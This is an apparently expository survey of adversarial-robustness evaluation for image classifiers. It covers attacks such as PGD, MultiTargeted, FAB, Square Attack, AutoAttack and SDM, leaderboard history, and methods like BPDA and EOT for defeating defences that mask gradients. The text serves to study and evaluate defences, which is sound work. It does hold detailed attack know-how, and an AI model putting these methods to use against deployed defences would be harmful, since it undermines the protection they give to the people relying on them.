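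Random starting points have different pixels, but the network may give them all nearly the same scores. Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, therefore choose starting points with more varied scores. Before each restart, they draw a random weight between −1 and 1 for every class, take two gradient steps that raise the weighted sum of the scores, and begin PGD from there. On a robust CIFAR-10 network, this raised the average distance between the scores at different starting points from 0.38 to 6.41. Two ordinary PGD steps raised it only to 0.43, so the gain came from the random directions, not the extra movement.

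Tashiro and colleagues also compared the two kinds of start using equal computation, with 20 restarts each. Accuracy on the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues fell from 46.06% to 44.45%. On MNIST the difference was only 0.1 points. They suspect that the MNIST network is closer to linear, so varied pictures already produce varied scores.

Gowal and colleagues traced some failed attacks to the margin loss, which always targets the highest-scoring wrong class. In their example, which has a one-dimensional input and three classes, only class 2 can overtake the correct class, and only at the left end of the allowed range. When PGD starts on the right, class 1 is the leading wrong class, so PGD moves to the right end, where class 1 still scores below the correct class. Half of all starts fail this way, so an attack with two random starts succeeds 75% of the time. Their MultiTargeted attack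 runs PGD once for each wrong class t with the loss z_t − z_y, so in this example it always succeeds with two runs.

If the network is exactly linear across the allowed changes, running MultiTargeted once per wrong class is guaranteed to find the worst change. Gowal and colleagues report that adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks are nearly linear close to a picture, which would explain why the method does well on them. With the same number of gradient computations, MultiTargeted reduced the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues to 44.05%, compared with 44.51% for carefully tuned PGD. On a TRADES network, it reduced accuracy to 53.07%, compared with 53.70% for PGD. PGD did better on the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, reducing accuracy to 88.21%, compared with 88.43% for MultiTargeted. That network is far from linear near its pictures, so using the computation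 for more restarts with a single loss worked better.

### The boundary attack FAB

PGD looks for the most harmful picture within a budget. The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, or FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the answer, and the evaluator checks afterwards whether that change fits the budget. One run therefore gives an accuracy figure for every budget. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, describe these steps:

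1. At the current picture, treat the network as linear and estimate the distance to the decision boundary of each wrong class. For ℓ∞ changes, this is the gap between the two scores divided by the sum of the absolute differences between their gradients. A gap of 2 and a sum of 100 give a distance of 0.02, or about 5/255.
2. Take the nearest boundary. Find the closest point on it to the current picture, and the closest point on it to the original.
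3. Move to a mixture of these two points, slightly past the boundary. The share given to the second point keeps the search near the original.
4. If the network now answers wrongly, record the picture, move a tenth of the way back towards the original, and repeat.

FAB ends with a short search between the original picture and the best adversarial one it found, which makes the change even smaller. It has no step size to tune. Multiplying all the scores by a constant scales both the gap between scores and the gradients by the same factor, so the attack follows the same path.

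### The gradient-free Square Attack

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack that uses only the network's scores. It first covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, randomly shifting each colour in each stripe up or down by the full budget, ε. It then picks a square at a random position and sets each colour throughout the square to either ε above or ε below its original value. If the correct class's lead shrinks, the attack keeps the change; otherwise it discards the change and tries another square.

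The squares shrink on a fixed schedule. With the settings AutoAttack uses, they start 29 pixels wide on a 32-by-32 picture and end 4 pixels wide. Successful ℓ∞ attacks usually change nearly every value by the full budget, so Andriushchenko and colleagues search only among such changes. The design also reflects the fact that convolutional networks, which scan a picture with small filters, are especially sensitive to stripes and to blocks of uniform change.

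### How AutoAttack combines its four parts

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack from two versions of Auto-PGD, FAB and Square Attack, and fixed every setting in advance. An evaluator cannot weaken the test by tuning it badly, and results for different networks are comparable. The second version of Auto-PGD attacks nine wrong classes in turn, as MultiTargeted does, with the loss

targeted DLR = −( z_y − z_t ) / ( z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2 ).

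The denominator differs from the one in the plain DLR loss because the old one would keep the loss at −1 whenever the correct class ranked first and the target third, leaving the attack no gradient to follow. On datasets with more than ten classes, the attack targets the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image. FAB uses the same nine targets, which keeps its computation from growing with the number of classes.

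Results on the two networks of Mądry and colleagues show what each part contributes. The budgets are 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.3 for MNIST.

| Part | Effort per image | Accuracy left, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy left, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | 1 run of 100 steps | 44.75% | 90.57% |
| Auto-PGD with targeted DLR | 9 runs of 100 steps | 44.28% | 90.57% |
| FAB, targeted | 9 runs of 100 steps | 44.75% | 93.69% |
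| Square Attack | 5,000 queries | 53.10% | 88.56% |
| All four, worst case per image | | 44.04% | 88.50% |

Of the four attacks in AutoAttack, Square Attack is by far the weakest on CIFAR-10 and the strongest on MNIST. Across the 49 networks that Croce and Hein re-tested, Auto-PGD with targeted DLR was the most dependable and never fell more than 12 points behind the best of the four. The largest shortfall was 89 points for Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, 70 for Square Attack and 59 for FAB. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and do not claim it is the strongest possible attack.

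### SDM's stages and tests

Sequential Difference Maximization (SDM) directly targets the condition that version A failed to meet in the example above. It tries to increase P_τ − P_y, where P_y is the probability of the correct class and P_τ is the highest probability of any wrong class. Liu and colleagues argue that maximizing this difference from the start tends to get stuck, so they split the optimization into five stages.

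The first stage only lowers P_y. While the network still answers correctly, each later stage n raises

( P_τ − P_y ) / ( P_τ − P₍ₙ₎ ),

where P₍ₙ₎ is the n-th largest probability. In stage 2, P₍₂₎ is P_τ itself. Only a tiny constant, there to prevent division by zero, remains in the denominator, and the stage simply raises the difference. In stages 3 to 5 the top of the fraction is negative, so a larger denominator also raises the loss. The attack therefore pushes down the third, fourth and fifth classes in turn, which frees probability for the leading wrong class. Once the network answers wrongly, the denominator takes another form that keeps the pressure in the same direction. Each stage starts where the previous one ended. A run of 500 steps goes through the five stages four times, with 25 steps per stage.

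Liu and colleagues tested SDM on networks trained with the method of Mądry and colleagues or with one of three later variants, MART, HAT and LOAT. PGD, the Carlini-Wagner attack and SDM each ran for 500 steps, and Auto-PGD had ten restarts of 50 steps each. The table gives the remaining accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for one network design, converted from the attack success rates they report. In the last column, SDM replaces Auto-PGD inside AutoAttack.

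| Training | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | Auto-PGD | SDM | AutoAttack | AutoAttack with SDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 43.45% | 43.72% | 42.72% | 41.21% | 41.30% | 40.98% |
| MART | 51.53% | 46.30% | 50.63% | 45.57% | 44.90% | 44.65% |
| HAT | 53.09% | 49.37% | 52.34% | 47.08% | 46.76% | 46.22% |
| LOAT | 54.90% | 50.72% | 54.04% | 48.96% | 48.61% | 48.20% |

SDM lowers accuracy by 4.23 points more than Auto-PGD on average. But on the three later variants, the older Carlini-Wagner attack closes more than half of that gap, so much of SDM's advantage comes from comparing it with attacks that do not target the margin. The advantage also depends on the perturbation budget, and Auto-PGD does slightly better on the first network at budgets of 16/255 and above.

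In an appendix, Liu and colleagues make the fairer comparison, between SDM and AutoAttack. They tested eight networks, four trained on CIFAR-10 and four on CIFAR-100. AutoAttack was stronger on six of them, and its average success rate was 0.25 percentage points higher, but SDM needed only 15% to 20% as much computation. On one large ImageNet network, AutoAttack took 112 hours on a single graphics processor and had a success rate of 70.52%, while SDM took about three hours and had a success rate of 70.31%. Including SDM in AutoAttack raised AutoAttack's average success rate by 0.41 points.

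### What small gaps say about convergence

On the first network in the table, SDM succeeded on 1.51% of the test images, about 151 images, where Auto-PGD failed. This equals the difference between their overall success rates, so there was practically no image on which only Auto-PGD succeeded. PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack each succeeded on some images where the other failed. Both succeeded on 54.71% of the images, only PGD on 1.84%, and only the Carlini-Wagner attack on 1.57%.

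A large overlap between similar attacks makes the search look more complete than it is, because images that are hard for one gradient attack tend to be hard for the next. If the two attacks missed vulnerable images independently of each other, their overlap would imply that both had missed under 0.1% of the test set. Together they succeeded on 58.12% of the test set, but AutoAttack with SDM succeeded on 59.02% of the same images, so both had missed at least 0.9%.

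If one attack finds more failures than another, the difference is the minimum amount by which the weaker attack overstates robust accuracy. It doesn't limit how much the stronger attack may also overstate it. On the four CIFAR-10 networks in the table, AutoAttack overstated robust accuracy by at least 0.25 to 0.54 points, because the version with SDM found that many more failures.

The long series of attacks on the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues is more reassuring. AutoAttack reduced the network's accuracy to 44.04%, a combination of PGD and MultiTargeted to 44.03%, and a tuned attack with diversified starts to 44.00%. These methods use different losses and starting points, and part of AutoAttack uses no gradients. Known kinds of attack seem close to their limit on this network, though they could all miss the same adversarial examples.

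In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded 20-step PGD runs on three small networks that classify pictures of clothing, one with ordinary training and two with adversarial training at budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. The average loss levelled off before the last step, which Durgule took as a sign that 20 steps were roughly enough for the attack to converge. Croce and Hein's experiments give a reason to doubt this, since PGD's loss also levelled off there while Auto-PGD reached higher values.

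Durgule's main finding is that smooth paths are a poor guide to robustness. The two adversarially trained networks had similar loss curves, but their accuracy at a budget of 0.2 was 8.35% and 68.24%. This contrast is weaker evidence than it seems, because the curves come from attacks at a budget of 0.1, where the networks scored 72.98% and 75.26%. The gradient directions are stronger evidence. Although the networks were about equally robust at 0.1, the average similarity between successive gradients at the first step was 0.758 on one and 0.198 on the other, where 1 means the same direction.

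Durgule found that the step at which each image first fooled the network was more informative than the loss. If new images are still fooling the network in the last few steps, the attack needs more steps, but even if none are, the attack may just be stuck. In tests by Liu and colleagues, PGD succeeded on 56.55% of the images after 500 steps, and SDM exceeded that with ten.

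## How measured robustness has fallen and risen since 2017

A network's measured robustness can only fall as attacks improve, but the best figure across all networks has risen because developers have kept training more robust ones. Two networks that Mądry and colleagues released in 2017 have the longest record of declining measured robustness.

### Two networks under attack

After the secret phase of the MNIST contest, Mądry and colleagues published the network's weights and opened a second leaderboard for white-box attacks. They ran a similar contest on CIFAR-10. The table lists the main changes in measured robustness for both networks, at perturbation budgets of 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

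| Network | Date | Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | November 2017 | PGD, 100 steps | 92.52% |
| MNIST | November 2017 | The same, with 50 random restarts | 89.62% |
| MNIST | May 2018 | Gradient attack on the gap between two scores | 88.85% |
| MNIST | August 2019 | MultiTargeted | 88.36% |
| MNIST | February 2020 | PGD with diversified starts | 88.13% |
| MNIST | August 2021 | Guided Local Attack | 88.00% |
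| CIFAR-10 | December 2017 | PGD, 20 steps | 47.04% |
| CIFAR-10 | August 2018 | The same, with 10 random restarts | 45.21% |
| CIFAR-10 | August 2018 | Distributionally Adversarial Attack | 44.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2019 | MultiTargeted | 44.03% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2020 | PGD with diversified starts | 44.00% |

The MNIST network's measured robust accuracy fell by 4.52 percentage points, or 452 of the 10,000 test images. Restarts alone accounted for 290 of these on the day the leaderboard opened. Later attacks took almost four years to fool the network on the other 162, including eighteen months for the last 13.

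A single run of PGD on the MNIST network found failures on 7.48% of the images. At least 12.00% were failures, so the run missed more than a third of those now known. On CIFAR-10, the first 20-step run found about 95% of the failures known by 2020.

Tashiro and colleagues compared the computation behind these figures. The MultiTargeted attack of Gowal and colleagues used 180,000 gradient steps per CIFAR-10 image to reach 44.03%. Diversified starts reached 44.45% with 400 steps and 44.00% with 3,000. On CIFAR-10, then, the newer attack mainly reduced the computation needed to reach a low figure. On MNIST, reaching 88.13% still took a million steps per image.

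### The re-test of 2020

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 networks from 35 recently published defences. They used the developers' weights where they could get them and retrained the other networks from the released code. For the 49 networks without built-in randomness, they kept AutoAttack's settings fixed and attacked the whole test set, except on ImageNet, where they used 1,000 images. Some of the originally reported figures came from part of a test set, so sampling error may explain some of the smaller differences between those figures and AutoAttack's.

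AutoAttack lowered the published figure for 48 of these 49 networks. The developers of the remaining network had attacked it with 180 restarts of 200 steps each, and AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of their result. The median drop was 3.9 points. Thirty-six networks stayed within 10 points of their published figure, two lost between 10 and 20 points, and 11 lost more than 20, including eight that lost more than 30.

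Adversarially trained networks appear at both ends of this range. The table compares six of them on CIFAR-10, at a perturbation budget of or very near 8/255.

| Training | Claimed | Left by Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | Left by AutoAttack | Drop from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.04% | 3.00 |
| TRADES | 56.43% | 55.28% | 53.08% | 3.35 |
| Extra unlabelled photographs | 62.5% | 61.74% | 59.53% | 2.97 |
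| Feature scattering | 60.6% | 64.42% | 36.64% | 23.96 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 68.7% | 71.40% | 36.45% | 32.25 |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 58.6% | 59.09% | 29.35% | 29.25 |

Feature scattering and adversarial interpolation change how the trainer picks the altered images. Feature scattering changes images to disturb the network's internal features, without using the correct label. Adversarial interpolation changes each training image so that its features move closer to those of another image.

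A competent attack using the cross-entropy loss would have seemed to confirm all six claims. It left the last three networks with more accuracy than their developers had claimed. Changing the loss exposed part of the problem. The feature-scattering network kept 48.96% accuracy under an attack with the plain DLR loss and five restarts, but only 37.29% when the attack targeted nine wrong classes in turn. The same change to targeted attacks lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network by only 1.75 percentage points.

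The corrections also changed the ranking. In the published figures, feature scattering was about 14 points more robust than the network of Mądry and colleagues, and adversarial interpolation about 22 points more. After the re-test, both were more than 7 points less robust than that network. Their training had still given them some robustness, since they kept over 36% accuracy under an attack that left several other defences with almost none.

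One pair of networks in the re-test helps to separate the effect of adversarial training from that of a new training loss. The developers had replaced cross-entropy with the new loss and reported 31.4% robust accuracy without adversarial training and 55.0% with it. AutoAttack reduced these figures to 0.00% and 43.48%, so the new loss on its own gave no protection against AutoAttack.

Croce and Hein also used an adjusted version of AutoAttack to test nine cases in which the defence used randomness. In three of them, they averaged the gradient over 20 computations at each step. They skipped the averaging in the other six because the randomness had little influence. Accuracy under attack was lower than claimed in all nine cases, and by more than 10 points in seven. One of these defences included adversarial training, and its accuracy fell from a claimed 52.8% to 26.3%.

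Later attacks have changed these corrected figures very little. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) tested 47 networks with an attack that adjusts to each one. The attack records which starting directions succeeded and favours similar ones in later restarts. Before each restart, it also sorts the images by margin loss, drops a growing share of those with the lowest loss, and spends more steps on the rest. It reduced accuracy further than AutoAttack did on every network, but only by 0.1 points on average, and it needed less than a fifth as many gradient computations. The TRADES network's accuracy under attack fell by a further 0.07 points, to 53.01%. Accuracy fell to 36.31% for the feature-scattering network and 36.21% for the adversarial-interpolation network.

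### From 44% to 74% on CIFAR-10

The RobustBench leaderboard ranks networks by the lowest accuracy that any accepted evaluation has left them. On 2 April 2026, its CIFAR-10 list for changes of up to 8/255 had the network of Mądry and colleagues at 44.04% and the best network of Bartoldson and colleagues in first place at 73.71%. (An entry called MeanSparse scored 75.28% under AutoAttack but ranks second, because a tailored attack reduced it to 73.10%.)

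Most of the top entries are WideResNets, convolutional networks named for their depth and width. A WideResNet-34-10 has 34 layers and is ten times as wide as the basic design. The leaderboard also lists any extra photographs or synthetic images used in training. Comparing otherwise similar entries gives a rough idea of how much the architecture and the extra data each contribute.

| What changed | What stayed the same | Robust accuracy | Gain |
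|---|---|---|---|
| Training method, 2018 to 2022 | WideResNet-34-10, no added images | 44.04% to 58.04% | 14.00 |
| Extra real photographs | WideResNet-70-16, same paper | 57.14% to 65.87% | 8.73 |
| 50 million synthetic images instead of 1 million | WideResNet-70-16 | 64.20% to 70.69% | 6.49 |
| Size, from WideResNet-28-10 to 70-16 | 1 million synthetic images | 60.73% to 64.20% | 3.47 |
| Size, from WideResNet-82-8 to 94-16 | 300 million synthetic images | 71.59% to 73.71% | 2.12 |
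| Redesigned layers | 50 million synthetic images, same nominal size | 70.69% to 71.07% | 0.38 |

These gains do not add up to the whole rise, because they start from different networks and some of the comparisons changed more than one thing at once. The network with 50 million images also had a better image generator and trained for 2,000 passes instead of 800. Still, added images were clearly necessary for the second half of the rise. The best entry without added images, real or synthetic, has 58.09% robust accuracy, and all 37 entries above it used them or built on a network that had.

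The last increase, from the 70.69% of Wang and colleagues to 73.71%, is the hardest to attribute to individual changes because Bartoldson and colleagues made four at once: a better generator, six times as many synthetic images, a larger network and five times as many training passes.

The leaderboard also gives some evidence of how tight these upper bounds are. For 11 entries, the developers had run MultiTargeted as well as AutoAttack, and the combination lowered the figures by only 0.01 to 0.13 points, too little to explain a climb of almost 30 points. But the two attacks have closely related designs and may miss the same failures.

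### Vision transformers

In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (AAAI 2025), Wu, Song and colleagues reported that their best vision transformer reached 74.97% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack (74.94% in their detailed results) and 95.76% clean accuracy. Its AutoAttack figure is higher than the 73.71% of the network in first place on the April 2026 leaderboard. A vision transformer cuts a picture into small patches and computes how each patch relates to the others. Earlier transformers had done worse than WideResNets on CIFAR-10, which Wu and colleagues attribute to overfitting to a small dataset. They trained theirs with TRADES and the 50 million synthetic images of Wang and colleagues.

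| Network | Weights | Training passes | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 of Wang and colleagues | 267 million | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Smaller transformer | 85 million | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| Smaller transformer | 85 million | 6,000 | 94.92% | 72.52% |
| Larger transformer | 302 million | 2,000 | 94.75% | 72.17% |
| Larger transformer | 302 million | 10,000 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

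Trained on the same images for the same number of passes, the smaller transformer beat the WideResNet by 0.62 points with less than a third as many weights. Switching to the larger transformer added 0.86 points, and training it five times as long added another 2.80. Most of the 4.28-point lead over Wang and colleagues came from longer training. The transformers used a different optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, but a smaller WideResNet gained only 0.11 points from that optimiser, so the change of optimiser probably does not explain the lead.

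Synthetic images mattered far more than the choice of architecture. In shorter runs of 1,000 passes, the smaller transformer kept 56.85% accuracy under 40-step PGD when trained only on real CIFAR-10 images, and 73.77% when trained with nine synthetic images for every real one. This attack is weaker than AutoAttack, but that can't explain a difference as large as 17 points.

The evidence for 74.97% is weaker than for the older records. Wu and colleagues tested with AutoAttack alone, and their network was not on the leaderboard in April 2026. They also compared training settings by accuracy on the test images, which tends to favour settings that suit those particular images. The effect is probably small, since accuracy varied by only 0.62 points across the values they tried for TRADES's β. The stronger attacks that followed AutoAttack have usually lowered the measured accuracy of plain adversarially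 trained networks by well under a point, and a drop of that size would leave the transformer ahead of 73.71%. But most of those tests were on convolutional networks, so they may not predict how much a new attack would lower a transformer's accuracy.

### The cost in clean accuracy

In July 2026, Bunzel (*VanillaBench*, 2026) measured the loss of clean accuracy for all 186 robust networks on four RobustBench leaderboards, the newest of them from 2024. He subtracted the clean accuracy of an ordinarily trained network from that of each robust network. He did this with several ordinary networks, including the best on record for the dataset and one with the same or a similar architecture.

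| Dataset and budget | Networks | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Gap to the best ordinary network | Gap to a similar architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | −12.01 | −7.59 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | −7.71 | −3.50 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | −29.47 | −17.47 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | −17.88 | −8.52 |

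CIFAR-100 has images of the same size as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes, and both clean and robust accuracy are much lower on it. Comparing an adversarially trained network with the best ordinary network exaggerates how much adversarial training reduces accuracy, because the ordinary network often has a better architecture too. Comparing it with an ordinary network of similar architecture is fairer but less exact, since Bunzel found an exact match for only 90 of the 186 networks. For WideResNet-70-16, he had to use the published accuracy of a much smaller WideResNet, 95.34%. A larger ordinary network might well do better than that, in which case the true gap is larger than the table suggests. With exact matches only, the gap on CIFAR-100 shrinks from 17.47 to 13.96 points, while the gap on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 grows slightly, from 7.59 to 7.92.

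On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy has risen along with robust accuracy. The best ordinary network has a clean accuracy of 99.50%. Mądry and colleagues' network, at 87.14%, was 12.4 points below that, while Bartoldson and colleagues' best network is 5.8 points below and Wu and colleagues' best transformer is 3.7 points below. Raising β in TRADES still increases robust accuracy at the expense of clean accuracy, but better data and longer training have improved both. The remaining gap looks larger when measured in errors. The best ordinary network misclassifies 0.5% of unaltered images, and Bartoldson and colleagues' network misclassifies 6.3%, more than twelve times as many.

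Progress on ImageNet has been just as large, though at half the perturbation budget. In 2020, Croce and Hein re-tested an adversarially trained ImageNet network with a claimed robust accuracy of 33.38% and found 27.6%, with 63.4% clean accuracy. The most robust ImageNet network in Bunzel's survey, a transformer with the MeanSparse addition, has 62.12% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Its clean accuracy is 78.80%, which is 12.2 points below that of the best ordinary network. On CIFAR-10, tailored attacks lowered the robust accuracy of two MeanSparse networks to 2.18 and 3.14 points below their AutoAttack results, so the ImageNet figure may also be a few points too high.

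## Hidden gradients and attacks designed for one defence

PGD and most of AutoAttack follow the gradient of a loss, so they work only if the gradient leads towards harmful inputs. In gradient masking, a defence makes gradients useless to an attacker but leaves the harmful inputs in place. The network then scores well under standard attacks, but the score overstates its robustness. To expose gradient masking, evaluators often need an adaptive attack, which they design for one particular defence after its developers have finalised it.

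### Shattered, random and vanishing gradients

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed to be robust to white-box attacks, but none had a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, the paper's term for gradient masking that results from a defence's design. Athalye and colleagues' attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partly.

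Shattered gradients are missing or wrong. Thermometer encoding, one of the seven defences, replaces each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 and 0.69 both become 1111110000, but raising 0.69 by 8/255 changes its code to 1111111000. That change may greatly alter the network's output, yet the derivative at 0.69 is zero because a tiny change in brightness doesn't change the code. Rounding errors can also shatter gradients, even when every operation is mathematically smooth.

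Stochastic gradients come from random choices that the defence makes at test time. One of the seven defences randomly resized and padded each ImageNet picture before classifying it. A gradient computed for one size and position is a poor estimate of the gradient for another.

Gradients vanish or explode when a defence feeds the output of one computation into the next many times. PixelDefend, for example, uses a generative network to clean up each picture before classification. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by some factor at each stage of such a chain. If every stage halves it, 20 stages shrink it to about a millionth of its original size.

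### BPDA and averaging over randomness

Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) deals with shattered gradients. The attacker runs the picture forward through the real defence, but computes the gradient as if a smooth function of similar shape stood in place of the unusable part. Suppose a defence cleans the picture with a function g and then classifies it with a network f. Since g(x) is close to x, the attacker can treat the slope of g as 1:

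∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇_z f(z), computed at z = g(x).

The attacker cleans the picture, computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned version, and applies the resulting step to the original. Each step is slightly wrong, so BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack. The forward pass has to stay exact. When Athalye and colleagues used the smooth function in both the forward and backward passes on two of the defences, the attack worked far less well or not at all.

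Expectation over Transformation (EOT) deals with randomness. At every step, the attacker draws K random transformations t₁, …, t_K from the same distribution as the defence and averages the gradients:

∇ₓ E[ f(t(x)) ] ≈ (1/K) · Σₖ ∇ₓ f(tₖ(x)).

The average points towards changes that mislead the network across many random draws. Against the resizing defence, EOT lowered accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0%, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong all ten times. Another defence randomly switched off units inside the network, and averaging over ten draws was enough to reduce its CIFAR-10 accuracy to 0% at a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255).

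When a defence's cleaning step makes gradients vanish or explode, the attacker can write the picture as x = h(z), where h produces only pictures that the cleaning step leaves unchanged, and adjust z instead of x. The gradient then no longer passes through the cleaning step. BPDA can also bypass a long computation, and it reduced PixelDefend's accuracy under attack from a claimed 46% to 9%.

The developers of thermometer encoding combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under their white-box attack. Pictures crafted on a separate, ordinary adversarially trained network lowered accuracy to 67%, and the fact that this transfer attack beat the white-box one was a sign that something was wrong. Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump in the encoding with a gradual ramp on the backward pass, and accuracy fell to 30%, well below the 47% that the network of Mądry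 and colleagues had at the time without any encoding. The developers had used their weak attack in training, so the network was never trained on the altered pictures that a stronger attack finds.

### Why Mądry and colleagues' network passed

Athalye and colleagues concluded that Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training does not cause obfuscated gradients. Gradient attacks succeeded on some images, as they should if the gradients are useful, but did not reduce accuracy below the published figure. Mądry and colleagues had also run every check for gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues recommend.

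Later attacks support this conclusion for CIFAR-10, where the gradient-free Square Attack did much worse than Auto-PGD. On the MNIST network, Square Attack did better than Auto-PGD, so gradient-based attacks seem to miss some of that network's failures. When a defence covered both datasets, Athalye and colleagues tested it only on the larger one, so their finding does not extend to MNIST.

### When single-step training suddenly fails

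A network can also learn to mask its gradients during adversarial training. Single-step training saves computation by using FGSM instead of PGD, so it uses only the one altered picture that FGSM reaches. In the two-input example that compared the two attacks, the classifier was still right on the FGSM picture but wrong on the one PGD found. Training on the FGSM picture would give a loss of about 0.006 and hardly change the weights, so the failure that PGD found would remain. Bending the loss so that FGSM misses such failures lowers the training loss just as well as becoming robust does.

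During single-step training, accuracy under PGD may rise for many passes through the data and then collapse to almost zero within a few more, while accuracy under FGSM stays high. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named this catastrophic overfitting in *Fast is better than free*. They started the single step from a random point and stopped training when accuracy under PGD began to collapse. RobustBench lists their network at 43.21% robust accuracy, less than a percentage point below Mądry and colleagues' larger one, so single-step training can give real robustness if the collapse does not happen.

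This kind of masking should mislead only developers who test with FGSM alone, because PGD exposes it immediately. Masking that also defeats PGD is harder to detect.

### The thirteen defences of 2020

By 2020, most developers were testing their defences with adaptive attacks. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, re-examined thirteen defences published at leading conferences and got past all of them without new techniques. In many cases, the developers had reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence and had not adjusted it to their own.

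Several of the thirteen included adversarial training. The table gives their CIFAR-10 accuracy at a budget of 8/255.

| Defence | Original evaluation | Tramèr and colleagues | Adversarial training without the addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all | 50.0% | 0.16% | – |
| ME-Net | 50% | 32% | over 40% |
| Mixup inference | about 57% | 43.9% | 42.5% |
| One detector per class | 55% | 37% | higher than 37% |

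ME-Net deletes random pixels from each picture, rebuilds the picture with a matrix-estimation method, and classifies the result. The deletion is random, and the rebuilding has no usable gradient. The developers attacked ME-Net with BPDA, treating the deletion and rebuilding as if they left the picture unchanged, and trained the network against the same attack. They also restarted the attack several times, but each gradient reflected only one random choice of pixels.

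Tramèr and colleagues first repeated that attack with 200 steps and got the same 50%. They then averaged each gradient over 40 different random selections, which lowered accuracy to 32%. The same network design reaches over 40% with adversarial training alone, so adding ME-Net made the network less robust. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that the attack used in training was too weak to find the worst altered pictures, as with thermometer encoding. The accuracy of a version of ME-Net without adversarial training fell from 35% to 15%.

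They also checked BPDA's assumption that deleting and rebuilding pixels leaves a picture almost unchanged. The assumption was inaccurate, because the rebuilt pictures were nearly identical to the ones with missing pixels, not to the originals. But using a more exact gradient through the deletion step made the attack slightly weaker. They then took the version without adversarial training, removed the deletion and rebuilding steps, and attacked the classifier alone. They could not get its accuracy below 10%, so training on damaged pictures had apparently given it a little real robustness.

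Mixup inference blends each input with other images and averages the network's scores over the blends. Its developers tested it by running several separate attacks and averaging the finished perturbations, but averaging perturbations that fail usually produces another that fails. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged over the blends at every step of the attack, which reduced accuracy to within 1.4 points of the same network's accuracy without blending.

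Adaptive evaluations can also fail without any masking. The last defence in the table trains a detector for each class and answers with the class whose detector gives the highest score, or rejects the picture if that score is too low. The developers' attack was designed to raise the highest score among the wrong classes, but it could do this by raising all the scores together, which leaves the answer unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted each wrong class in turn and raised its score relative to the others. With the threshold set to reject 5% of ordinary pictures, this lowered accuracy from 55% to 37%. Running the attack for longer with more restarts lowered it by only about one more point.

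### Parts added to a trained network

AutoAttack is fixed in advance, so none of its attacks is designed for an unusual component in a defence. Three entries on RobustBench's April 2026 CIFAR-10 list add such a component to an adversarially trained network. The last column gives the network's lowest known accuracy before the addition.

| Addition | AutoAttack | Best known attack | Network before the addition |
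|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the largest network of Bartoldson and colleagues | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse, on a network with redesigned layers | 72.08% | 68.94% | 71.07% |
| Neural-ODE block | 71.28% | 64.20% | 66.56% |

The additions seem to raise robust accuracy by 1.57, 1.01 and 4.72 points under AutoAttack, but the tailored attacks bring all three networks below the robust accuracy they had before the additions.

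MeanSparse replaces internal values that lie close to their average with the average. Inside that range, small changes to a value have no effect, so the gradient through it is zero. Combining both versions of Auto-PGD with BPDA recovered enough of the gradient to remove the apparent gain. The measurements therefore give no evidence that MeanSparse made the larger network more robust. They don't prove that it made the network less robust either, because 73.10% and 73.71% are both upper bounds and come from different attacks. In July 2026, Bunzel's survey, which used AutoAttack figures for every network, still called the larger network with MeanSparse the most robust in its category, at 75.28%.

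A neural-ODE block computes its output by solving a differential equation in a series of small steps. The best attack on a network with this block also used images crafted on the network without it. Tramèr and colleagues note that transfer attacks are often weak, even between networks of the same design, but can be strong when the attacker has a nearly identical network that is easier to attack. When a defence adds a part to a published network, the attacker can use the published version as that easier network.

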